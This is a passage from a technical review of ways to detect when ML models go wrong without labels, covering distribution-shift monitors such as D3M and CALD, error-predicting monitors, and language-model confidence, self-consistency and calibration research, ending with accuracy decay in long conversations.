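D3M's guarantees apply to an idealised version of the method, monitoring a yes-or-no classifier under covariate shift. This version considers every available classifier that does well on source data and picks the one that disagrees most with the model. If none of these classifiers disagrees with the model more on target data than on source data, the false-alarm rate is at most about the chosen level, given enough training data.

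That condition is stricter than accuracy staying the same. A model tested only on adults' X-rays may also be right about every child's. But if other classifiers that do equally well on adults disagree with it about the children, the guarantee doesn't rule out an alarm. The paper also gives a condition under which more disagreement would imply lower accuracy, but no real shift can meet it. Disagreement would have to rise by at least twice the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any set of inputs, and it can rise by at most that difference itself.

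The idealised monitor can also miss harm. Suppose one alternative classifier disagrees with the model on 2% of source images and 10% of target images, while another disagrees on 12% and 8%. The first classifier's increase suggests a problem, but the maximum disagreement has fallen from 12% to 10%. In such cases the detection rate is at best roughly the false-alarm rate, however much data the monitor collects. This can't happen if some alternative's disagreement rises by more than twice the model's source error rate, which is one reason to start with an accurate model.

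Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to lower accuracy: heart patients from other hospitals, tumour slides from another hospital, and a newly collected set of photographs. D3M's detection rates depended strongly on batch size.

| Cases per batch | Heart patients | Photographs | Tumour slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
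| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Detectron, an earlier method that trains disagreeing models for each new batch, detected 82%, 83% and 96% with batches of 50. D3M's results are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose its settings partly by how well they detected these same shifts, and counted only training runs whose false-alarm rate on source data was below 10%. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for heart patients in batches of 50.

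D3M was also tested on a model that predicts death within 14 days, using records of over 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. The model's performance barely changed over several years of new admissions, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. In another test, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, and patients over 85 were added after training. Its performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the drop.

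Smaller batches detect a fall in accuracy sooner but raise more false alarms. Suppose accuracy falls by 10 points and every batch has the detection rate shown for photographs. Batches of 10 detect the fall after 25 images on average, during which the model makes 2.5 extra mistakes. Batches of 200 take about 200 images, with 20 extra mistakes. But if the false-alarm rate is 10% per batch, stable data would cause about one false alarm every 100 images with batches of 10, and one every 2,000 images with batches of 200.

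D3M raises no alarm if a shift causes all the alternative versions to make the same mistakes. The versions share every layer but the last, so each one, like Rosenfeld and Garg's critic, gives the same output for two X-rays if the network computes the same features for both.

The 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues adapts the idea to TabPFN and TabICL in a monitor called CALD. CALD briefly retrains the model's final layers to answer a fixed set of labelled source cases correctly while contradicting the model's original answers on the new batch. When the new cases resemble the source cases, these two aims conflict and the loss on the labelled cases stays high. If the new cases differ enough, the model can achieve both aims, so CALD raises an alarm when that loss is unusually low.

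With TabICL, CALD detected 95% of harmful batches and raised an alarm on 43% of harmless ones, compared with 95% and 55% for plain confidence. With TabPFN, the figures were 77% and 53%. The researchers chose a training setting using data from the known shifts, which favours CALD, though a fixed setting gave similar results on average. Their proof that CALD works covers only extreme shifts, and none of the ten datasets they checked met its condition.

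### A second model that predicts errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) estimates $e(x)$ more directly, by training a second model on labelled data to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. Predicting the error can be easier than the original task if the first model fails mainly on certain groups, because the second model only has to recognise those groups.

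The second model's predictions are usually poor, so the method uses them only to sort cases into high and low expected error. On labelled source data, it chooses the pair of thresholds, one for true error and one for predicted error, that catches the most high-error cases while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. In production, the monitor tracks the share of cases that the second model flags.

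Suppose 20% of source cases have high error. The second model correctly flags 12% of all cases and falsely flags 3%, for a total of 15%. In production, the total rises to 25%. If false flags still make up at most 3% of all cases, at least 22% of cases now have high error. The first version of the test compares this 22% with the original 20%, an increase of 2 points. The second version compares it with the 12% that the second model correctly flagged before, an increase of 10 points. The second version therefore detects more shifts, but it can also raise a false alarm if the share of high-error cases stays the same and the second model correctly flags more of them.

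### Looking after every case

To avoid the false alarms that come from repeated testing, Amoukou and colleagues use a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that are wider than ordinary ones and are all correct at once with a stated probability. If $m_t$ is the true average up to case $t$ and $L_t$ is the computed lower bound, then

$$P\bigl(m_t\ge L_t\text{ for every }t\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

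The monitor can check after every case and stop at any time. It raises an alarm when the lower bound for production data exceeds the upper bound for source data plus a tolerance.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses a related idea, testing by betting, to monitor a model's risk. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the error rate is within its limit. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Raising an alarm at 20 units therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however long the monitor runs.

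These guarantees limit false alarms but not delay. Amoukou and colleagues test the average since monitoring began, as does *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), so a long stable period dilutes a new problem. If the error rate rises by $r$ after $T$ stable cases, the average at case $t$ has risen by only

$$r\,\frac{t-T}{t}.$$

Suppose the error rate rises by 10 points, and the alarm goes off once the average error rate since the monitor started has risen by 2 points. If the change comes after 1,000 stable cases, the alarm goes off 250 cases later, by which time the model has made 25 extra mistakes. After 100,000 stable cases, the delay is 25,000 cases, with 2,500 extra mistakes. Restarting the monitor regularly shortens the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

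### How well error prediction works

Amoukou and colleagues generated 7,273 shifts in four datasets by leaving groups out of the training data and reintroducing them later. They counted a shift as harmful if the same test raised an alarm when given the true errors. The label-free test detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler test that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The second models explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, so even weak predictions were useful for sorting cases.

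Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained an income classifier for each American state on 2014 data and tested it on the other states and on later years. The label-free test detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The shifts began at case 3,300, and the average alarm came 427 cases later. If a shift adds 5 points to the error rate, the classifier makes about 21 extra mistakes during that delay. If the monitor misses the same shift, the classifier makes 50 extra mistakes per 1,000 cases until someone finds the problem another way.

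They also compared their test with Detectron on health survey data. With 8,593 new cases, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their test detected 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that false flags are no more common in production than in the source data. This held in only about half of the experiments, though where it failed, the excess was often below 1 percentage point. A larger excess would cause false alarms. This could happen if a new scanner made many easy images look like ones the classifier used to get wrong.

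If the second model fails to detect new errors, the monitor raises no alarm, and no guarantee covers this. A second model trained on adults' X-rays may not detect that the classifier fails on children's. Under a pure concept shift, the inputs don't change, so the second model's predictions don't either. X-rays may also contain little information for predicting errors. Badea and colleagues trained small error predictors for their classifiers, but these explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in errors and were poor guides to harm. They say their predictors were too weak for this to be a fair test of the method.

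### When the population and the data pipeline change together

An alarm doesn't show what to fix. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that neither D3M nor the method of Amoukou and colleagues includes a procedure for responding to an alarm. Counterfactual model testing, which Leest and colleagues published in October 2026, estimates how much each known fault in the data reduces the model's performance.

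Software faults and real changes in users can occur together, which makes it hard to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. In a music-subscription example with both, importance weighting misestimated the F1 score by 0.11, compared with 0.06 when assuming no change.

Counterfactual testing reproduces both changes on old records whose correct answers are known. Suppose the software now fails to find the age of 60% of users and fills in an average. The method has four steps:

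1. Use the software's own logs to find the fault and measure how often it occurs.
2. Delete the age from old records at the same rate and fill in the average, as the live software does.
3. Weight the old records to resemble current users, using only information that the fault doesn't affect, such as country.
4. Run the model on the altered records and score it against the known answers.

Running the test again with the ages restored shows how much a repair would improve the score. That improvement is a direct measure of the harm. A fault that affects many records is harmless if it hardly changes the score.

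Leest and colleagues added artificial faults to real datasets. On the subscription data with missing values, the combined method's accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. For F1, the errors were 6.8, 9.9 and 11.2 points, respectively. On loan defaults with missing values, though, assuming no change gave a slightly better F1 estimate (off by 2.9 points, against 3.4 for the combined method). In most of these experiments, the researchers specified which faults were present. When they introduced four faults at once but left some out of the information given to the method, its errors grew with the number left out.

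They also simulated twelve weeks of monitoring with five faults. In week 6, the software failed to find many users' profiles, but fixing this would have helped little, while correcting a changed list of payment methods would have helped the most. In week 12, updating old activity data would have lowered the F1 score because the model would have caught fewer cancellations.

The method has no trained error predictor that a shift could break, but it relies on the old answers still being right for similar users. In week 8, the share of users who cancelled nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply, even without the artificial faults, but the test missed the drop in performance. A company relying on the test would have learned of the drop only when the labels arrived 37 days later. If the company scored 1,000 subscriptions a day and accuracy had fallen by 5 percentage points, it would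 have made 1,850 extra wrong predictions by then.

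## Does a language model's confidence or self-consistency show when it is wrong?

A language model's confidence is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so it helps somewhat in finding errors. It fails on questions where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. On one set of hard science questions, 48% of the answers that GPT-4.1 repeated at least 80% of the time were wrong.

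### Five signals

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so unlike an image classifier, it has no obvious single measure of confidence. Researchers use five signals instead.

**Token probability.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text, but this shrinks as the text gets longer. Researchers therefore usually average the logarithms:

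$$\bar\ell=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the $T$ tokens in the answer. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36, and the average log-probability corresponds to 0.71 per token.

**Stated confidence.** The prompt asks the model to write a number next to its answer, such as "90%".

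To measure **P(True)**, researchers show the model its own answer in a second prompt and ask whether the answer is true. The signal is the probability the model assigns to the token "True". Some providers hide token probabilities, so researchers ask those models to write the probability as a number instead.

**Self-consistency** is the share of a model's answers that match its most common answer when it answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.

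**Semantic entropy.** This measures how widely the repeated answers spread over different meanings. If $s_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$, then

$$H=-\sum_c s_c\ln s_c.$$

Semantic entropy is zero if all of a model's sampled answers to a question mean the same thing. A second model usually groups the answers by meaning, treating two as equivalent if each implies the other.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times:

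| Answer | Times |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 |
| It's Canberra | 2 |
| Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory | 1 |
| Sydney | 2 |
| Melbourne | 1 |

Seven of the ten answers mean Canberra, so self-consistency is 70%. The shares of the three meanings are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.80. Counting the five wordings as different answers would give 1.47 and make the model look less certain than it is. If the three wrong answers had all been Sydney, self-consistency would still be 70%, but semantic entropy would fall to 0.61.

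Neither self-consistency nor semantic entropy depends on which answer is right. If seven of the ten sampled answers had been Sydney, two Canberra and one Melbourne, self-consistency would still be 70% and semantic entropy 0.80.

### How often do repeated answers turn out wrong?

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested self-consistency on 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected the answers by asking each of their assigned questions 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

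Each runner compared two set-ups on the same questions: nano and mini, mini with and without an instruction to reason step by step, or mini and the full GPT-4.1. In the table, accuracy is the share of questions on which the most common answer was right. The rank correlations measure how closely agreement tracked that answer's correctness.

| Set-up | Average agreement, GPQA | Accuracy, GPQA | Wrong when agreement was at least 80%, GPQA | Rank correlation, GPQA | Rank correlation, AIME |
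|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Mini, compared with nano | 83% | 51% | 43% | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Mini, no reasoning instruction | 80% | 52% | 39% | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Mini, told to reason | 79% | 58% | 28% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | 82% | 52% | 36% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

All twelve correlations were positive and statistically significant, but none reached 0.6. GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement on GPQA and the lowest correlation, and it was no more accurate than mini. It reached 80% agreement on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%).

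Many of these errors recurred regardless of who wrote the prompt. On 28% of the GPQA questions, everyone who tested GPT-4.1 found at least 80% agreement among its answers, but at most 30% of the answers were correct.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and asked again, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content across orders on only 56% of the questions, and mini's on 35%. Shuffling can therefore expose some unstable answers that plain repetition would miss.

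In a smaller check, Ding asked three of Anthropic's Claude models the same 48 questions, ten times each. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both got wrong. GPT-4.1 matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14 such questions and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Given how often each model picks each letter, chance would produce matches on about 30% to 40% of these questions, so the excess for Opus could be chance. Agreement among a model's own ten answers was a better guide to correctness for Sonnet, with a rank correlation of 0.74 and an error rate of 20% at high agreement, than for Opus, the most self-consistent of the three, with 0.44 and 36%.

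The main results are for old models. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and isn't trained to reason at length before answering, so 48% isn't an error rate for current models. The exact model versions weren't recorded either, although Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than mini (89% against 82%), and both were 48% accurate. Some of GPQA's official answers may be wrong, which would make correct answers look like confident errors. The study covers only single questions with short answers, not long conversations or an agent's whole tasks.

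### Why repetition can grow without accuracy growing

When a model answers the same question repeatedly, its answers are draws from the same probability distribution. Sampling more answers gives a more precise estimate of that distribution but adds no new information about the question. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and we take the more common one. The table shows how often that answer is right.

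| Chance that a single answer is right | Vote of 11 | Vote of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 93% |
| 40% | 25% | 7% |

If half of a test's questions are of each kind, accuracy stays at 50% however many votes the model casts.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports similar gains and losses on GPQA Diamond with two small, older models. Choosing the most common of 64 answers raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. The averages still rose because some gains were very large, up to 70 percentage points on one question. On the questions where Llama-3-8B's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only 29% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

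In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's data to test how far a model's tendency to favour one wrong answer explains such agreement. For each question, they estimated the relative frequency of each wrong answer from other runners' results, then simulated independent draws at those frequencies. The simulations reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong GPQA results, and 59% to 78% on AIME. In a separate test of five openly available models, the simulations reproduced nearly all of the agreement. The analysis doesn't explain why a model favours particular wrong answers.

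Agreement grows when a model concentrates more probability on its top answer. If it gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, cubing these and rescaling them to total 100% gives 78%, 17% and 5%. Agreement rises by 28 points, but the top answer is the same and no more likely to be right. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of sampling, has exactly this effect on one-token answers. Ding suggests that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may have a similar effect, but did not test this.

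Larger models don't necessarily make fewer of the errors that repeat on every attempt. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) asked Qwen and Llama models of different sizes each question 16 times. Errors that varied between attempts became much rarer as the models grew. Errors that the models repeated every time stayed about as common or became slightly more common, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

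Tan and colleagues then tested how well several signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the ranges of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions:

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
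| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors largely because of how those errors are defined. If every attempt has the same meaning, the entropy is zero, and no correct answer can have lower entropy. A probe is a small network that predicts errors from the numbers inside a language model. It needs labeled training data, and the probes in this table learned from the other set of questions. The last row adds a probe that uses the activity of a second language model as it processes the first model's answer.

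The second model helps because the two models often get different questions wrong. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. This doesn't contradict Ding's result, which covers only questions that both models got wrong.

Repeated errors also occur outside science and trivia. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B gave the same answer in all eight attempts on 82% of questions about financial documents. Its accuracy was 70%. Of all its answers, 19% were both unanimous and wrong, so about 23% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

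### Do newer models give better signals?

On easier questions, newer models' confidence can be a good sign of whether their answers are right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions, which they answered with 91% and 92% accuracy. Stated confidence usually ranked right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet. P(True), which the models gave as a written number, scored 0.92 and 0.96. Agreement with three further answers scored lower, at 0.77 and 0.79. All three repeated the original error in four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Sonnet's eight.

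These figures are imprecise because there were so few mistakes. The test also puts self-consistency at a disadvantage, because three further answers allow only four levels of agreement. When Ding compared the signals on 50 GPQA questions, with 50 answers to each, self-consistency had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31), followed by stated confidence (0.21) and P(True) (0.19). Those differences were also within the margin of error.

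A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept the models' answers fixed and requested confidence in two other ways, one of which asked for the probability of being wrong. The scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and the scores for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold.

Stated confidence is less informative when a model nearly always gives a high number. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as question-answering agents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in almost all its answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence was close to its accuracy in one condition of the test and somewhat too high in the other.

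More recent models aren't always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares models by the Brier score, the average squared error of their confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. That is worse than models from the previous generation, and worse than the 0.25 a model would score by always stating 50% confidence.

### Recalibrating from agreement

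Self-consistency works better with many samples and a wider range of difficulty. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested nine reasoning models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. With 100 answers per question, self-consistency had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for token probability and 0.64 for stated confidence.

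Generating 100 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Zollo and colleagues developed BASC, a method that uses pairs of answers to recalibrate token probability without labels. Suppose the model answers 100 questions with a token probability of about 0.9, then answers each of them again. If the second answer matches the first on 70 questions, BASC lowers the confidence from 90% to 70%. One pair is weak evidence about its own question, but many pairs together show how much agreement to expect at each level of token probability. After this correction, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

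Let $C$ be the corrected confidence, $S$ the chance that another answer would agree, and $Z$ a variable that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The calibration error at each level of confidence then has an upper limit:

$$\bigl|\mathbb E[Z\mid C]-C\bigr|\le\bigl|\mathbb E[S\mid C]-C\bigr|+\bigl|\mathbb E[Z-S\mid C]\bigr|.$$

The first term on the right shrinks as the number of unlabelled questions grows. The second term is the gap between accuracy and agreement, which cannot be measured from any amount of unlabelled data. If a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a question, BASC learns to assign that answer high confidence.

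Zollo and colleagues also tested BASC when the questions changed after calibration. The three tests switched between groups of languages, between two collections of mathematics problems, and between collections of science and general-knowledge questions. The learned score in the table is a version of BASC that first trains a predictor to estimate agreement from the model's internal activity.

| Signal | AUROC, no shift | ECE, no shift | ECE, new languages | ECE, new mathematics | ECE, new question collections |
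|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Token probability | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Token probability with BASC | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Learned score with BASC | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Self-consistency, 100 answers | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

BASC greatly improves calibration, but corrected token probability ranks answers no better than the original. The correction carried over well to new languages but less well to new collections of questions. For mathematics, corrected token probability was worse calibrated than the original after the shift.

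Agreement can also save computation. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stopped asking once the answers agreed enough reached the same accuracy with an average of 20 answers instead of 50. This works as long as further answers wouldn't change the agreed answer, even if that answer is wrong.

### Signals and predictors on unfamiliar questions

A predictor trained on labelled questions can lose its value when the questions change. Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, compared token probability with a predictor that estimates from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. The predictor learned from 1,000 labelled questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Averaged over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, these were the AUROC scores:

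| Signal | New questions from MMLU-Pro | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Trained predictor | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The predictor had learned which MMLU-Pro questions are hard, which helped little with trivia. Token probability still worked because it depends on the model's own response. Training alone doesn't explain the predictor's failure. The probes that Tan and colleagues trained on one set of questions still worked on another, probably because they used the model's activity after it had answered.

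Token probability also has weaknesses when a model reasons before answering. In Bahuguna's tests, the average token probability over a reasoning chain of about 600 tokens mostly reflected how predictable the prose was. The probability of the final answer letter alone didn't help to choose between answers to the same question. Even when an answer disagreed with the model's most common one, the model typically gave the chosen letter hundreds of millions of times the probability of the next most likely option. By then the model has settled on an answer, so the last token is nearly certain whether or not the reasoning was sound.

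*Trust in One Round* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that token probability detected errors about as well as guessing on three sets of factual claims and biographies, with an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.51. This is weak evidence against token probability, because the answers came from GPT-4o and the probabilities from a different model.

### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can learn better calibrated confidence from questions with known answers. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The training target for the first statement is the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and the target for the second is whether the answer it gave is right.

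The training penalises the squared gap between confidence and target. If an answer has a probability $\pi$ of being right, stating a confidence of $p$ incurs an average penalty of

$$\pi(1-p)^2+(1-\pi)p^2=(p-\pi)^2+\pi(1-\pi),$$

which is lowest when $p=\pi$. The model also receives a reward for right answers. Without it, the model could score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, then tested it on mathematics and other subjects. SimpleQA is a set of factual questions, nearly all of which the model got wrong. The table shows the confidence the model stated after answering.

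| Test | CALIBER's accuracy | ECE before training | ECE after rewarding only right answers | ECE with CALIBER | AUROC with CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Trivia | 63% | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38% | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Rewarding only right answers made calibration worse on all three unfamiliar tests. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 3 points and calibration error by 19. CALIBER reduced calibration error on every test, but its confidence remained far too high on SimpleQA. On GPQA, its confidence was fairly well calibrated but hardly better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

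The second statement of confidence added a little information. On the three unfamiliar tests, confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points during reasoning when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

### Confidence in the question or in the answer

A confidence score can rank answers well without depending on what the answer is. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulates a score that reflects only how hard a question is. If the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, this score is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.83. But it gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same confidence as answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", so it can't help choose between them.

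Xia and colleagues tested whether real scores behave like this. They sampled ten answers per question from 11 language models and computed confidence in ten ways, including token probability, P(True) and stated confidence. They measured how much more confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. In their simulation, a confidence score that perfectly tracked correctness would reach 1 on this measure, and one based only on question difficulty would get 0.

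On two of the question collections, averages over the models ranged from 0 to 0.25. P(True) was among the most responsive methods, at 0.18 and 0.25. Stated confidence averaged only 0.03 and 0.07, which is roughly like giving "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 85%. One of the ten methods uses only the model's activity from before it answers, so its score can't depend on the answer.

Xia and colleagues didn't test self-consistency or semantic entropy. The share of attempts that give a particular answer does depend on the answer (70% for Canberra and 20% for Sydney in the ten attempts above), while semantic entropy is a single number for the whole question.

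### Estimating accuracy over a batch

A score can estimate a batch's average accuracy even if it doesn't distinguish between answers to the same question. If accuracy falls because users ask harder questions, a score that tracks difficulty can reveal the drop. But the score has to be calibrated, or at least wrong by a constant amount.

Average agreement isn't a calibrated estimate of accuracy. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's average agreement was 89%, but its accuracy was 48%. Difference of confidences, which subtracts the fall in confidence from a known accuracy, can correct a constant error. This method can be tried on Ding's averages by using agreement instead of confidence, with GPQA as the labelled source data and AIME as the unlabelled target data.

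| Set-up | Average agreement, AIME | Estimate from the fall in agreement | True accuracy, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 39% | 3% | 23% |
| Mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | 46% | 16% | 24% |
| Mini, told to reason | 61% | 40% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 5% | 17% |

Average agreement overestimated accuracy by 16 to 29 points, while the corrected estimates were 4 to 20 points too low. Both correctly showed that accuracy was lower on AIME. The move to AIME is a severe test because going from four options to a thousand possible answers lowers agreement for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

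An estimate of accuracy based on average confidence can't be off by more than the expected calibration error (ECE) on the same data. For the learned score with BASC, the average error is therefore at most 8 points on new languages and 16 on new question collections. For CALIBER on SimpleQA, the limit is 30 points, even though the training was designed to improve calibration.

The error also may not stay constant when the model itself changes. On the same GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's average agreement was 7 points higher than mini's, while its accuracy was 4 points lower. If a provider had replaced mini with GPT-4.1, a monitor tracking agreement would have recorded an improvement.

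## Can decay be seen during a long conversation?

A language model can lose most of its accuracy within twenty turns (each a user message and the model's reply) while its replies stay fluent and consistent with one another. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested several signals on such conversations, and none gave an early warning that worked across models.

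### How a wrong answer carries forward

Because a language model's context includes its own earlier replies, one mistake can affect later answers. Suppose a warehouse holds 40 crates and 30 more arrive, but the model gives the new total as 60. Then 15 crates leave, and it answers 45 instead of 55. The subtraction is right, and asking again would probably produce the same answer, because every attempt starts from the same 60.

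In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) planted a counting error in a model's conversation. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, processed a list of records and numbered each one. Around the hundredth record, Serval edited the model's own line in the conversation to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still too high by 10 after another 16 to 20 records. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in every run.

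Serval also inserted irrelevant text before every record. The model's count then went wrong in all 20 runs and rarely recovered, though it never went wrong without the insertions. The model also had to copy a code and add two numbers from each record. Its errors on those tasks did not clearly increase, so a monitor that checked only the addition would have missed the problem.

Errors in the conversation can also make new errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. Every turn named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers scored only the change from the previous total, so an inherited error didn't count against the model. Accuracy on each new step still fell as the runs went on. A model with a constant 99% chance of getting each step right would make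 an error in half of its runs by step 69, but its accuracy on each new step would stay at 99%.

To find the cause of the decay, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier replies to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Telling models to check their answers didn't fully prevent it, but removing the earlier history helped. Qwen3 models that reason before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

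### What a conversation costs

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split the instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and revealed them one turn at a time. Across 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote correct database queries for 93% of the whole instructions and 46% of the split ones. Listing all the pieces in a single message lowered scores by only about 5%, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

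The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on that answer. Their best attempts were only 16% worse than when they received the whole instruction at once, but the gap between the best and worst attempts at the same instruction more than doubled. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decline to a mismatch between what users mean and what models understand, not to a lack of ability.

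Newer models still lose accuracy this way. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same split instructions and found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points on a 100-point scale and Grok 4.5 lost 16, compared with 19 for the older GPT-4o. The problem also appears in tasks without exact answers. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75 to 59 out of 100 after the first turn, although follow-up questions may also be harder to answer.

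### Accuracy over 100 turns

Şenol's first study used 48 maths problems, each revealed over four to nine turns. The models answered once with the full conversation and once with only the user's messages. Keeping the models' replies in the conversation lowered GPT-4o-mini's success on the final question from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's success fell from 96% to 85%, but this drop could be due to chance.

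The second study used 100-turn conversations about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory containers and project milestones. Each message reported events and asked a question, and a program computed the correct answer. Şenol first matched the difficulty to each model, so that harder questions couldn't explain a fall in accuracy. For comparison, the models also answered the same questions using a summary of the current facts, such as the stock in each warehouse, instead of the conversation. The same program wrote this summary, so it was always correct.

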